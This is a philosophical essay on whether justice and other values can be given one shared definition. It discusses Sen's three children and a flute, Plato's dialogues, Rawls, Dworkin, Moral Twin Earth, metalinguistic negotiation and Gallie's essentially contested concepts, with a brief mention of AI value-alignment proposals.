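# Whether justice and other values can be given a single shared definition

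## What would a single shared definition of justice be?

Justice is a standard by which people judge laws, institutions and each other's conduct. Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether anyone can state that standard once for everybody. The same question arises for other value words, such as "good" and "beautiful", which people everywhere use while disagreeing about what they apply to. A single shared definition would be a statement of what such a word requires, shared by everyone who uses it and exact enough to apply to new cases. Social scientists also debate the question, as do some writers on artificial intelligence, who want to know whether a machine could act on the values of billions of people at once.

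### Three children and a flute

The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), illustrates the difficulty with three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it. Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own. Carla spent months making the flute, and had just finished when the other two tried to take it from her. All three children accept these facts. Someone has to decide who gets the flute, and Sen observes that a person who had heard only one of the children would find that child's case strong.

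Each claim rests on a different account of what justice requires. An economic egalitarian, who wants to narrow the gaps between people's means, would tend to favour Bob. A libertarian would favour Carla, because people have a right to what they produce. Sen adds that left-wing Marxists can hold this view too, although Marx came to prefer distribution according to need. A utilitarian, who wants the most happiness overall, would give weight to the pleasure Anne would get from playing, but would find the case harder to decide than the others would, because Bob has so little that his gain might be larger, and letting people keep what they make encourages them to go on making things.

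Łukasz Dominiak (2014), in *Three Rival Visions of Distributive Justice*, objects that Anne's claim is Aristotelian, not utilitarian, because it gives the flute to the player on the grounds that flutes are for playing well. If he is right, the case contains four accounts of justice, not three. Dominiak also denies that the decision is hard, because Carla owned the flute before the quarrel began and the other claims therefore come second to hers.

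Sen draws the opposite lesson from it. The children agree about what is good for a child, since all three treat having the flute as an advantage. Each also gives a reason that a stranger with nothing to gain could give, so their disagreement is about more than self-interest. Sen concludes that there may be no perfectly just arrangement on which impartial people would agree.

### Word, concept and conception

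Anne, Bob and Carla could all use the word "just" and mean to talk about the same thing. Philosophers call that thing the concept of justice, and they call each account of what it requires a conception. "The maker keeps what she makes" expresses one conception, and "give most to whoever has least" expresses another. Georg Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, traces the popular form of this distinction to the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, the concept rules out arbitrary distinctions between persons and requires a proper balance between their claims, while a conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

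All three children could accept Rawls's wording, but it would not help them decide who gets the flute. A definition that could settle their dispute would have to be a conception of justice.

### Socrates' demand

The search for such a definition goes back to Plato's dialogues. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had tied up a workman who killed one of the family's slaves and left him in a ditch, where he died of hunger and cold while the father waited for religious advice from Athens. Euthyphro's relatives call the prosecution unholy, but he claims to know exactly what holiness is. When Socrates asks him to explain it, he gives an example, saying that holiness is what he is doing now. Socrates replies that he wanted "the essential aspect, by which all holy acts are holy", so that he could use it as a model for judging any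 act.

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates applies the same test to justice. After Cephalus, a rich old man, speaks of honesty and repaying debts, Socrates asks whether justice is simply telling the truth and returning what one has received. He gives the example of a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and demands them back. Nobody would think it just to return them, so the definition fails. One counterexample is enough because Socrates wants a definition that holds in every case.

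Cephalus' son Polemarchus then offers the poet Simonides' saying that justice is giving each person his due, which he takes to mean doing good to friends and harm to enemies. Socrates points out that people misjudge who their friends are, so Polemarchus limits the formula to friends who are good and enemies who are bad. Socrates answers that harming people makes them more unjust, which a just man cannot do, and Polemarchus gives up. Another guest, Thrasymachus, interrupts and tells Socrates to stop refuting other people's answers and give his own. His complaint is understandable, but "to each his due" had seemed safe because Anne, Bob and Carla could all accept it, since each asks for no more than their due.

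Socrates noticed that value words differ from some others in how people can settle disagreements about them. He tells Euthyphro that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, about size by measuring, and about weight by using scales. He knows of no such procedure for right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, or good and bad, and these are the disagreements that turn people into enemies. He adds that litigants in a law court accept that a wrongdoer should be punished, but argue about who did wrong.

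Everyone might share a definition of justice and still be mistaken. An argument about holiness in Plato's *Euthyphro* shows why. Euthyphro suggests that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it, and Euthyphro chooses the first. In that case, the gods' love can't be what makes it holy, even if they all agree. Someone who thinks that agreement alone makes a definition correct can escape the argument, but only by taking the option Euthyphro rejected, that the holy is holy because the gods love it, and applying it to justice.

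### Three senses of "shared"

People could already share a definition of justice, in that their judgments follow it whether or not they could put it into words. They could also share one in that they would all accept it on reflection, with better information and more consistent views. Or they could agree to adopt one, as a legislature fixes the meaning of a term in a statute, whatever its members privately believe. Even if people don't share a definition in one of these senses, they could still share one in another.

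Sen's theorists do not already use one conception of justice, since they reach different verdicts on the same facts, but this does not show where reflection would lead them. In the *Republic*, Polemarchus starts from a conception that Socrates rejects, which the translator Paul Shorey calls the formula of traditional Greek morality. After a short conversation, both men hold that it is never just to harm anyone. This is weak evidence about real people, because Plato wrote both parts and Shorey thinks at least one of the fallacies along the way is intentional. But it illustrates how people who use different conceptions could agree after reflection.

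Dominiak tries to produce such agreement over the flute. He argues that anyone who would give it to Bob or Anne must also accept things they will not like, beginning with an institution powerful enough to take it from Carla against her will. He calls this enforcer John and asks why John should be paid. If John deserves his wages because he worked for them, the egalitarian is applying to John the principle he refused to apply to Carla. The argument has some force against an egalitarian who thinks labour counts for nothing, but much less against one who thinks it counts for something and is outweighed in this case by Bob's poverty. Many people also accept tax collectors without feeling that they have contradicted themselves. So Dominiak's reasoning will mostly persuade readers who already hold views close to his. That is a reason for caution about relying on reflection to produce agreement,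 though it hardly proves that better arguments would fail too.

If reflection fails and the theorists never agree on what justice is, they might still adopt a common rule without changing their own conceptions of justice. A utilitarian could support "the maker keeps it" because of the incentive it creates, and a libertarian could support it as a matter of right. An egalitarian might accept it in return for a fund that buys toys for children like Bob.

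Conversely, all three children might believe that makers should keep what they make, and still believe it however long they thought about it, but the rule might never take effect because Anne and Bob want the flute.

### Five possible obstacles

People may fail to agree on a definition because they lack facts. Sen rules this out by having the children confirm one another's stories. If Anne and Bob had denied that Carla made the flute, a witness could have settled part of the quarrel. *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal The New Atlantis, describes a robot babysitter that must decide whether a child may have ice cream. Much of what the robot would need to know concerns nutrition and child development, and research could in principle provide it.

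Limited computation is a separate problem. A utilitarian judge might know every relevant fact about the three children and still be unable to work out the total effect of each choice. Dominiak lists some of the effects to be added up: the delight of Anne's listeners, Bob's suffering without toys, and Carla's sense of injustice if she loses her work. A faster calculator would help this judge, but not one who hadn't yet decided whether to add up happiness at all.

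People may also mean different things by the same word. Sen explains that classical Sanskrit has two words for justice. *Niti* is used chiefly for correct behaviour and proper organisation, and *nyaya* for justice as realised in people's actual lives. If an English speaker says it is just to leave the flute with Carla because the rules of property were followed, they may have something like *niti* in mind. Another speaker may be thinking of *nyaya* when they call it unjust because Bob still has nothing. Both could be right, and seeing that they meant different things would resolve part of their dispute.

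Dominiak finds a similar ambiguity in the word "should". "Who should get the flute?" can be about what a good person would do with it or about whether anyone may take it from Carla by force. One can consistently think that Carla ought to be generous and that nobody may compel her. *On Sen on comparative justice* raises the further possibility that, if values are as plural as Sen suggests, justice is one value among many rather than a master idea. Bob's need might then be a good reason to give him the flute without being a claim of justice.

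Conflicting interests can prolong a dispute even when the meaning is clear and the facts are known. Each child wants the flute, and people readily believe in the principle that favours them. One way to check whether interests explain the disagreement is to ask outsiders who have no stake in the result. Sen expects that they would disagree too.

The remaining possibility is that there is no fact about which conception of justice is correct. There may be no correct conception, or several may be equally well supported, with nothing to rank one above the rest. The second is closer to Sen's view, since he thinks all three claims have serious arguments behind them. This obstacle would be hard to recognise, because a disagreement that persists after every inquiry may mean that there is no answer or only that nobody has found it yet.

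### The sceptical argument

Some people hope that greater intelligence could overcome these obstacles, so it matters which one is at work. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an approach of this kind for artificial intelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to LessWrong's entry on the proposal, an AI would predict what an idealised humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and would look for the desires that converge. Those two conditions address missing facts and limited computation. Other conditions in the formula concern people's character and how far they had grown up together.

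According to the essay in The New Atlantis, weighing outcomes can settle ethical questions only for someone who has "certainty and consensus on how one values the different outcomes", and how to value them is precisely what moral inquiry is about. Knowledge and computing power can solve problems in science and mathematics, but there is little reason to expect that they will ever completely resolve ethics.

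1. Combining many people's views about a value into one rule requires a common conception of that value.
2. People have no common conception of justice, or of other values such as goodness and beauty.
3. They lack one because of the nature of the concept.
4. Therefore no increase in computation or intelligence will supply one.

A sceptic who claims that combining views requires a common conception of justice would have to account for procedures that seem to work without one. Three judges can vote on who gets the flute while holding three different conceptions of justice. The sceptic would need to show that such procedures break down, or that they already assume a conception of fairness, for instance in giving each judge one vote. The sceptic would also have to explain why agreement on particular verdicts and comparisons does not go far enough. Sen points out that the campaigners who fought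 to abolish slavery judged it an intolerable injustice without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like. He compares the search for the ideal to telling someone who must choose between a Picasso and a Dalí that the best picture in the world is the *Mona Lisa*.

How to support the claim that there is no common conception of justice depends on what "common" means. If the claim is that people do not already use the same conception, it is empirical, and the evidence would be how people in many societies judge cases like the flute, together with some check that they understand the word "justice" alike. If the claim is that people would not accept one on reflection, the sceptic has to say what ideal reflection is and why it would leave people divided, although nobody has carried it out. If the claim is that people could not adopt one, the evidence is how they bargain and make laws.

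A long history of dispute is not enough to show that the nature of the concept prevents agreement, since each of the other obstacles could produce the same history. The sceptic would have to find disagreement that remains among people who have the same facts, have finished their calculations, use their words in the same sense and have nothing to gain. Or he could argue from the concept itself, as the philosopher W. B. Gallie did when he held that endless dispute is part of the proper use of certain concepts.

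The conclusion follows only if "common conception" means the same thing throughout. For example, an argument that people do not already use one conception does not count against a rule that needs only a conception they agree to adopt. The sceptic must also show that intelligence cannot get around an obstacle in the concept. Cleverer people might draw a new distinction, replace the concept of justice with a more exact one, or design a compromise that everyone is willing to sign. The sceptic would have to explain why none of these would count as supplying a common conception.

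## Do people who disagree about justice mean the same thing by the word?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a disagreement with his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible and that even public schools were wrong. Without public schools, poorer families could not afford to educate their children, who would grow up illiterate. Nozick thought private charity should deal with this, and that if people gave too little, that was very bad but did not entitle the government to act. Putnam thought this view rested on an absolute right to property that had not been sufficiently argued for. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote the passage because the two men still disagreed even though both had apparently thought their positions through and knew the available facts.

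Suppose Nozick calls a school tax unjust and Putnam calls it just. They might be applying different tests. Nozick might call a tax just only if it respects property rights, and Putnam might call it just if it gives children something they need. If each man's test fixes what he means by "just", they can both be right, since a tax can violate property rights and also meet a need. Their dispute would then be verbal, meaning that it would disappear once they saw that they were using the word in different senses.

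When two people argue about whether a tax is just, hardly anyone who overheard them would believe that they only mean different things by the word. But if they truly disagree, they seem to need something in common beyond the word itself, and it is hard to say what. They can't share a test for telling just taxes from unjust ones, because that is what they are arguing about. If people who use the word "just" have nothing in common, a shared definition of justice would have no single thing to define, and even if they do have something in common, it might be too little to decide any case.

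### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The islanders, like the missionary, use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to bold, burly people who collect more scalps than average. They are surprised when he applies it to meek and gentle people. They understand that he is praising these people, and find only his choice odd. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), Plunkett and Sundell object to the stereotype in Hare's story, but retell it because philosophers still use the argument he drew from it.

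Hare argued that a missionary and a group of islanders meant the same thing by "good", even though he used it to praise gentle people and they used it to praise people who collected scalps. If his "good" meant, among other things, "doing no murder", and theirs meant "productive of maximum scalps", they would not be disagreeing, and Hare thought they plainly were. Since they applied the word to such different people, he located its meaning in the attitude that speakers use it to express. Philosophers call this kind of view non-cognitivism.

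On a similar account of justice, Nozick condemns the tax and Putnam backs it, and they disagree because the government can't do what both of them want. This explains the conflict well but does little to distinguish justice from other values. "Good", "just" and "beautiful" are all words of praise, and someone can oppose a tax as wasteful without thinking it unjust. A shared attitude of approval also doesn't give a legislator a criterion for judging the next tax.

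### Rawls's thin concept

Rawls's distinction between concept and conception offers more common ground. Under his concept of justice, institutions are just when they make "no arbitrary distinctions" between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules properly balance competing claims to the benefits of living together. If Nozick and Putnam both accept this, they share a concept of justice and differ only in their conceptions of it.

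Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, defended a similar distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He imagined telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He would have some examples in mind, but would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never considered. If one of them later convinced him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had covered it all along. He had asked them to follow the concept of fairness, and his own conception of it might be mistaken. This counts against the idea that a speaker's own test fixes the meaning of a word. People who change their minds about whether a tax is just usually think they were wrong before, rather than that they have changed what they mean by "just".

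The distinction works best where people can state the concept before settling any disputed cases. In Brun's example, everyone can agree that people are enfranchised if they have the right to vote, and then argue about age limits, residence or competence. Justice is harder, because deciding which distinctions between people are arbitrary largely decides which are unjust. Rawls's wording therefore could not settle the quarrel over the flute, and he did not expect it to settle such cases. According to *Human Dignity in Adjudication* (2014), a paper on how judges use the idea of dignity, he remarked that the distinction does not answer any important questions about justice.

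Brun objects that people may not share even this thin core. Antony Flew and Wallace Matson rejected Rawls's wording because justice traditionally means giving each person their due. Brun thinks they misread Rawls, who claimed to be describing the concept of justice but is better understood as proposing one. If so, Rawls's rivals can propose their own concepts, and the core no longer explains how they can disagree with him.

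For some words, theorists disagree even about the structure of the concept. Brun cites Christine Swanton's work on freedom, where theorists can't agree whether being free is a property of a person, a relation between a person and an obstacle, or a relation among a person, an obstacle and an action. So they have no common formula whose terms they could interpret differently. Theorists may also discover the concept only at the end of their work. Michael Hardimon found several concepts of race mixed together in ordinary talk, and he needed ideas from biology to separate one of them from the rest. Someone who reaches a concept this way has to show that rival theorists use it too, and Brun says they rarely do.

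### Justice as a practice of argument

In his later work, Dworkin stopped looking for a core that everyone agreed on. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a community whose members follow rules of courtesy, such as taking off their hats to nobles. At first, nobody asks why. Later, people come to think that courtesy has a point, perhaps showing respect, and that what it requires depends on this point. Some then argue that respect should go to those who have earned it, whatever their rank. The members now disagree about what courtesy is, but they are all interpreting the same practice.

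Dworkin argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that justice is an interpretive concept. He held that people can share such a concept without agreeing on a test for applying it, because they all take part in a practice of using it and treat its correct use as depending on the best justification of that practice. Nozick and Putnam could start from cases that both regard as clear, such as the injustice of slavery. Each could then explain what makes slavery unjust and argue that his explanation condemns or permits the school tax.

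This account allows for much deeper disagreement than Rawls's, but the best justification of a practice is itself a matter of values. A judge choosing between Nozick's explanation and Putnam's would need a view of what makes one justification better, and the two men would probably disagree about that as well. Dworkin accepted this consequence and thought that one interpretation could be correct even if nobody could prove it to those who rejected it. If he was right, there may be a correct conception of justice that people do not share and might never all accept.

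His account also leaves open how far one practice extends. Nozick and Putnam read the same books and lived under the same constitution, but Hare's missionary had never argued with the islanders before he landed. Two societies with separate traditions of argument might each have a best justification for its own. A single definition could cover billions of people only if they all took part in one practice, or could at least join one.

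### Moral Twin Earth

Richard Boyd proposed that people's causal connections with the world fix what their moral words refer to, whatever definitions they have in mind. He modelled this on words for natural kinds, such as "water". Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid that people drink is a chemical called XYZ instead of H2O. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains, people on the two planets use the word "water" in nearly identical ways, yet readers tend to judge that it refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. This judgment makes sense if the word refers to whichever substance causally regulates a community's use of it.

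Boyd holds that a word refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, passing on true beliefs, and deferring to experts. This explains how physicists with very different theories of the electron could all have been talking about electrons. Nozick and Putnam could likewise be talking about the same thing if the same natural property regulates how both of them use "just". A definition of justice would then be something to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. It would hold for everyone whose use of the word is regulated by that property, including people who had never heard the definition.

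Horgan and Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth to refute this theory. The argument applies to moral words in general, and it runs as follows for "right":

1. On Earth, the property that regulates people's use of "right" is one that a consequentialist theory describes, meaning a theory that judges actions by their results.
2. Moral Twin Earth is like Earth except that another property regulates the use of "right" there. A deontological theory, which judges actions by duties, describes that property.
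3. If Boyd is correct, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, just as "water" does.
4. An Earthling who calls a lie right because it saves a life therefore does not contradict a Twin Earthling who calls the same lie wrong.
5. But they do seem to contradict each other, so Boyd's theory gives the wrong result.

In a 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons give an argument with the same structure as Hare's, but against a theory that seemed able to explain disagreement between people with different standards. They grant, for the sake of argument, that all humans would converge on one consequentialist theory if they reflected ideally, but suppose that Martians would converge on a deontological one. If the two species met and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call a theory that denies this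 chauvinistic, because it ties the meaning of a word too closely to how one group uses it.

Horgan and Timmons then apply the argument to Nozick and Putnam. If different theories best describe the two men's considered judgments, and different properties regulate their moral words, Boyd's theory implies that neither man's moral words translate into the other's. Horgan and Timmons find this absurd. They admit that nobody can show that the two men had finished reflecting, but they think it would be desperate to insist that further reflection would lead them to agree.

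Some replies argue that the two planets cannot differ in this way. According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, the natural properties of human beings fix the reference of moral terms, so the moral facts cannot differ between two worlds unless the relevant natural facts do. This would help if the Twin Earthlings have the same nature as people on Earth, but it helps less with the Martians, who could have different needs and still seem able to argue with humans about right and wrong.

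Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, accepts that the two planets' words refer to different things but denies that this prevents genuine disagreement. Jorn Sonderholm questions whether readers' intuitions about such remote cases are reliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In the 1996 paper, they treat intuitions about meaning as fallible but often powerful evidence. The intuition is strong in this case, but it better supports the claim that the speakers disagree than any account of why they do. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) also treats the argument as ultimately mistaken, but as a serious challenge to the view that moral claims state facts even though moral terms have no analytic definitions.

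Boyd's defenders could appeal to truisms that every competent speaker accepts, such as that if an action is wrong, all things considered, one ought not to do it. Humans and Martians could both accept this. Horgan and Timmons answer that such truisms are not enough to pick out one property for each moral word. Rawls's wording has the same weakness, since it leaves so much open that almost everybody can accept it.

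### Negotiating over the word

When two people disagree, Hare, Horgan and Timmons all infer that the two mean the same thing by their words. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. They point out that the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about philosophical method, although the two never communicated. They define disagreement as a conflict between attitudes, such as beliefs, desires or plans. This conflict need not appear in the literal meaning of anything the two people say.

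David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that many disputes are metalinguistic negotiations, in which people use a word in competing ways and so argue, often without noticing, about how everyone should use it. In one of their examples, two speakers debate whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations definition of torture, and the other follows a narrower definition that the Bush administration promoted. Each may be saying something true by his own definition, but they still have a lot to argue about, because the choice of definition will affect how interrogators treat prisoners. Similarly, Nozick could be recommending a use of "unjust" that covers school taxes, and Putnam one that does not.

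Plunkett and Sundell claim that this explanation is plausible enough, in any area where people argue about values, that we can't simply infer shared meaning from disagreement. They don't claim that it fits all moral disputes. This helps the sceptic about a shared definition in one respect, because people's arguments about justice no longer show that they already share a concept of it. But negotiations over meaning can end in agreement. States agreed to adopt the United Nations definition of torture, for example, although they went on arguing about what it covers.

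However, people can negotiate over the best use of a word only if they share some idea of what the word is for. Nozick might think the purpose of "just" is to mark what a government may never do to its citizens, while Putnam might think its purpose is to guide how a society shares benefits and burdens. Each could then be recommending the right use for a different purpose, and they would again be talking past each other.

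In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast accepts that some disputes about values concern the use of words, but argues that Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on its existing social role. Rast proposes that value words have a core meaning, the lowest common denominator between speakers, which rests mainly on their need to coordinate their actions. That would give people who disagree about how to use a word a common starting point, but the core meaning would probably have as little content as Rawls's concept of justice.

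### Banning the word "just"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes a test for how much of a dispute is about a word. The parties stop using the word and look for another sentence they still disagree about as part of the same dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably was.

A libertarian might call a school tax unjust and a supporter of public schools might call it just, even though they agree on the facts, including how few children charity would reach. Suppose they stopped using the words "just" and "unjust", along with "fair", which they could use to restate the same dispute. The libertarian would now say that the government should not take money from people without their consent, even to teach children to read. The supporter would say that it should if the children would otherwise stay illiterate. They would still disagree about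 whether the government should collect the tax, so their dispute is about more than the word "just".

The test gives a different result if the libertarian thinks that the tax is unjust because it takes property without consent, but that the government should collect it anyway because illiteracy is worse. With the word banned, both speakers say that the government should collect the tax. They may still disagree about whether taxpayers have a legitimate complaint, or whether anyone owes them an apology. If they agree on those points too, their quarrel was only about whether to call the tax unjust. People can use the same sentences in a real dispute and a verbal one, so an observer has to question them further to find out which they are having.

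In the first version, the disagreement now depends on the word "should". The speakers could also ban "should", "ought" and "right", but they might soon run out of words in which to state their disagreement. Chalmers holds that some disputes, which he calls bedrock disputes, are too basic to restate in other terms. The libertarian and the supporter may have reached one, in which case they need a common understanding of "should" even if they have none of "just". Or opposed plans for the tax might be all they have in common, which is roughly what Hare thought about the missionary and the islanders.

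### From a fixed core to a shared starting point

Brun agrees with Rawls that rival theorists need something in common, but he looks for it in the judgments they start from. His account relies on reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for logic and Rawls applied to justice. A theorist begins with her commitments, the things she already accepts about a subject. One of Rawls's was that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. The theorist then looks for a theory that accounts for her commitments. It will almost certainly conflict with some of them, so she adjusts both the theory and her commitments until they agree.

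Someone developing a theory of justice could make her commitments agree with it too easily, by picking any theory and accepting whatever follows from it. So Brun adds two constraints. First, the person must be able to explain why she gave up a commitment, because otherwise she might end up with a theory of something else. Rawls held, for example, that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice. Second, her theory must have virtues such as exactness, simplicity and broad application, and how much each matters depends on the theory's purpose.

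A theorist working on the school tax might begin with three commitments: slavery is unjust, people may keep what they earn, and it is unjust to let a child grow up unable to read. She tries the theory that a law is just if it takes nothing from anyone without consent. This fits the first two commitments but conflicts with the third. She can keep the theory and decide that illiteracy is a misfortune rather than an injustice, which is close to the view Putnam attributed to Nozick. Or she can change the theory to allow taxes for basic education and give up the idea that people may keep everything they earn.

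Whichever she chooses, she ends up with more exact rules for using "just" than she started with. Brun compares this change to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means replacing an everyday concept with a similar one that serves a theoretical purpose better. Physicists did this when they replaced the concepts of warm and cold with the concept of temperature.

Brun holds that two theorists can avoid talking past each other if they start from sufficiently similar commitments. He doesn't require a common definition, only that each can correctly predict how the other will use the word in most simple, ordinary cases. Two theorists of democracy could meet this condition by agreeing that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not, even if they disagree about ancient Athens. Nozick and Putnam could meet it for "justice" by agreeing about slavery and racial discrimination.

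Even simple cases can cause confusion. Two people may agree that Macedonia is democratic when one means the country now called North Macedonia and the other means the region of Greece. Brun concedes that shared commitments depend on further shared commitments, but points out that definitions have the same problem, because people also have to agree on what the words in a definition mean.

It is less clear what the theorists have in common once each has revised the concept of justice. Brun says it would then be inappropriate to describe them as disputing the same concept. Their shared starting point explains how they became rivals, but they now disagree about which concept to adopt. This is close to the view of Plunkett and Sundell, whose work Brun draws on. He adds that a theorist can defend her concept by defending the theory it belongs to.

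Theorists with the same starting point may reach different theories because they made different background assumptions or wanted their theories for different purposes. Brun considers these differences harmless once people notice them. But he argues that two theorists could share all their commitments, assumptions and purposes and still reach different theories. They might deal with conflicts in a different order, or give different weight to simplicity and to keeping their original judgments, with no formula to show that either was wrong. They might also choose differently among equally acceptable revisions. Each theorist would then have to admit that the other's conception of justice was as well justified as her own, and neither could claim to have found the one definition everyone would accept on reflection.

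## Is endless dispute built into concepts such as justice?

Decades before Brun, W. B. Gallie made a stronger claim about why theorists of justice may never agree. He argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that endless dispute is part of using some concepts properly.

Gallie begins with the example of a dispute about a painting. If one person says the artist used oils and another says tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they argue about whether the picture is a work of art, they may not agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie thought a philosopher could respond in three ways: discover a meaning that everyone could accept, propose one for everyone to adopt, or explain why the dispute was bound to continue. Either of the first two would produce a shared definition. Gallie attempted the third for the concepts of art, democracy, social justice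 and a religious tradition such as Christianity.

He did not think that people who argue about these concepts are merely confused, because they keep arguing even after they learn that they use the word for different purposes. Each side still claims that its own use is the proper one, and supports the claim with respectable evidence and arguments.

### A championship without scores

Gallie explains his idea with an invented sport. Several teams play a game similar to skittles, bowling at a set of objects. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. The championship belongs to whichever team plays best, but no points system or official judge decides which team that is. There is no season either, so a team that leads today may fall behind tomorrow.

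Each team has a core of loyal supporters and tries to win over floating supporters with the quality of its play, helped by the noise and persuasiveness of its fans. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the "effective" champion. Fans of the other teams still call their own team "the champions", or perhaps "the true champions", because they sincerely believe that it plays better. The teams therefore compete both for the title and over what a team has to do to deserve it.

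### The seven conditions

Gallie sets out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, which he illustrates with the bowlers:

1. The concept is appraisive, which means that people use it to credit someone or something with a valued achievement. Fans who call a team "the champions" are praising its play.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, and every bowler has to give some attention to direction, height and the rest.
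3. People can describe the achievement in various ways, by ranking its parts differently. Before anyone has tried the rival styles, it is no more absurd to put speed first than to put direction first.
4. The concept is open, because the achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict. A fast team may have to adapt to a slow alley, and may win new admirers by doing so.
5. People use the concept aggressively and defensively. Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has at least some appreciation of the criteria they apply.
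6. The concept descends from an exemplar whose authority every side acknowledges. All the teams learned the game by imitating and adapting the play of one earlier team, or of a tradition of teams.
7. It is plausible that continuous competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible. The fast team might never have bowled so well without trying to win supporters from the accurate team.

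The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie argues for the first four by adding them one at a time. When people can rank a thing's features in different orders and only want to classify it, it would be absurd for them to insist on one order without some special reason based on evidence or method. If they are appraising an achievement, they have a reason to insist, since one order may be better than another for persuading people what to admire. The dispute would still end if experience showed that one order appeals to everybody. Gallie thinks this unlikely when the concept is open, because new circumstances may bring out virtues in a style that had seemed inferior.

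Gallie needs the last two conditions because confused people can argue in the same way. A critic could say that the teams only imagine they are playing the same game, when one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and that they would stop competing if they noticed. "The champions" would then stand for several concepts, and the argument about it would be verbal. Gallie replies that the teams are contesting one championship if they all model their play on the same exemplar and differ about what was best in it. If their rivalry also improves the play, they have good reason to keep using the disputed title.

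Scientists also have to choose between competing theories, but they acknowledge general methods for doing so, and so they eventually reject most theories decisively. Gallie sees no comparable method for deciding whether one team has done more with speed than another has done with direction. He also defends the competition only within limits, because it might undermine the achievement it was supposed to improve, or do too much harm, for instance if the fans neglected their work or split into hostile political camps.

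### How well does social justice fit?

Gallie admits that none of his examples conforms to the conditions "with perfect precision". He thinks the idea of a Christian life comes closest. He discusses social justice only briefly, but it seems to meet most of the defining conditions. People praise a society when they call it just. A just society has to do several things, such as rewarding effort, meeting needs and keeping promises. New circumstances raise new problems of justice, as when doctors discover a treatment but do not have enough for everyone. People also use the word against one another.

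Social justice fits less well with the condition that people can describe the achievement in various ways. Gallie thinks that art, religion and democracy can be described in indefinitely many ways, but he finds only two descriptions of social justice. In the first, which is based on merit and exchange, just arrangements give deserving individuals what they are due in return. In the second, which is based on cooperation and provision, people work together to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life.

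He labels these descriptions liberal and socialist, but thinks any morality worthy of the name includes both. In the Gospels, for example, the master in the parable of the talents praises servants who made a profit with his money, while the landowner in the parable of the vineyard pays his labourers the same however long they worked. Parents, too, sometimes encourage a child to show what she can do and sometimes tell her to pitch in for the family.

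Gallie's two descriptions of justice seem too few. In Sen's example of three children who each claim a flute, Carla made it, so her claim fits merit and exchange. Bob's poverty fits provision, although Gallie's wording limits the guarantee of a worthwhile life to people who cooperate. Anne's claim fits neither description unless being able to play is a kind of merit. Nozick's absolute right to property does not depend on merit either, since people can own things they have done nothing to deserve. But even two descriptions allow a great many conceptions of justice, because people can weigh merit and provision differently.

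Gallie was interested in the pair because it suggested a link to the central concepts of ethics, which philosophers usually expect every rational person to describe in the same way. He points out that everyone may agree about a few saintly people but disagree about who is "a good husband" or "a good Christian". He also questions the idea that duty is whatever any rational person would do in a similar situation, because many duties depend on a particular conception of social justice. If situations count as similar only when the people in them share that conception, this test of duty is trivial. If the conception is not part of the situation, the test cannot be applied to many of the most important cases.

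### Reasons that do not end the argument

Some philosophers would call a dispute rational only if everyone could eventually agree about it. Gallie replies that this is not one of the familiar standards people use to judge arguments. He imagines three teams, one of which plays fast, and a wavering supporter of the team whose style lies midway between the other two. A brilliant performance by the fast team, or a shrewd remark by one of its fans, makes her see more clearly what she had always admired in the exemplar, and she changes sides. The same performance slightly shakes the steadier supporters of her old team, who now expect it to respond. Supporters of the third team, whose style is furthest from the fast team's, at least take notice.

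According to Gallie, a team's performance can have a force that people recognise even if it does not convert them. A wavering supporter who switches teams because of it is justified, given what she knew and why she supported her old team. Similarly, a voter might oppose a school tax because she thinks people should be able to get ahead by their own efforts. If she learns that children in a town without schools have little chance of doing so, her own conception of justice gives her a reason to change her mind. Someone who objects to all taxation without consent could find the same fact troubling and still oppose the tax.

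Gallie adds that changing sides would not be justified if the supporter could put off the choice indefinitely, but he thinks life often forces people to choose. He also concedes that no logical argument explains why speed appeals to some people and accuracy to others. Part of the explanation must come from psychology or from their history.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's paper, Pennanen (2021) objects that this defence does not prove that the disputants are arguing about one concept, even if some conversions are rational. The voter could have reasonably given up one concept of justice for another.

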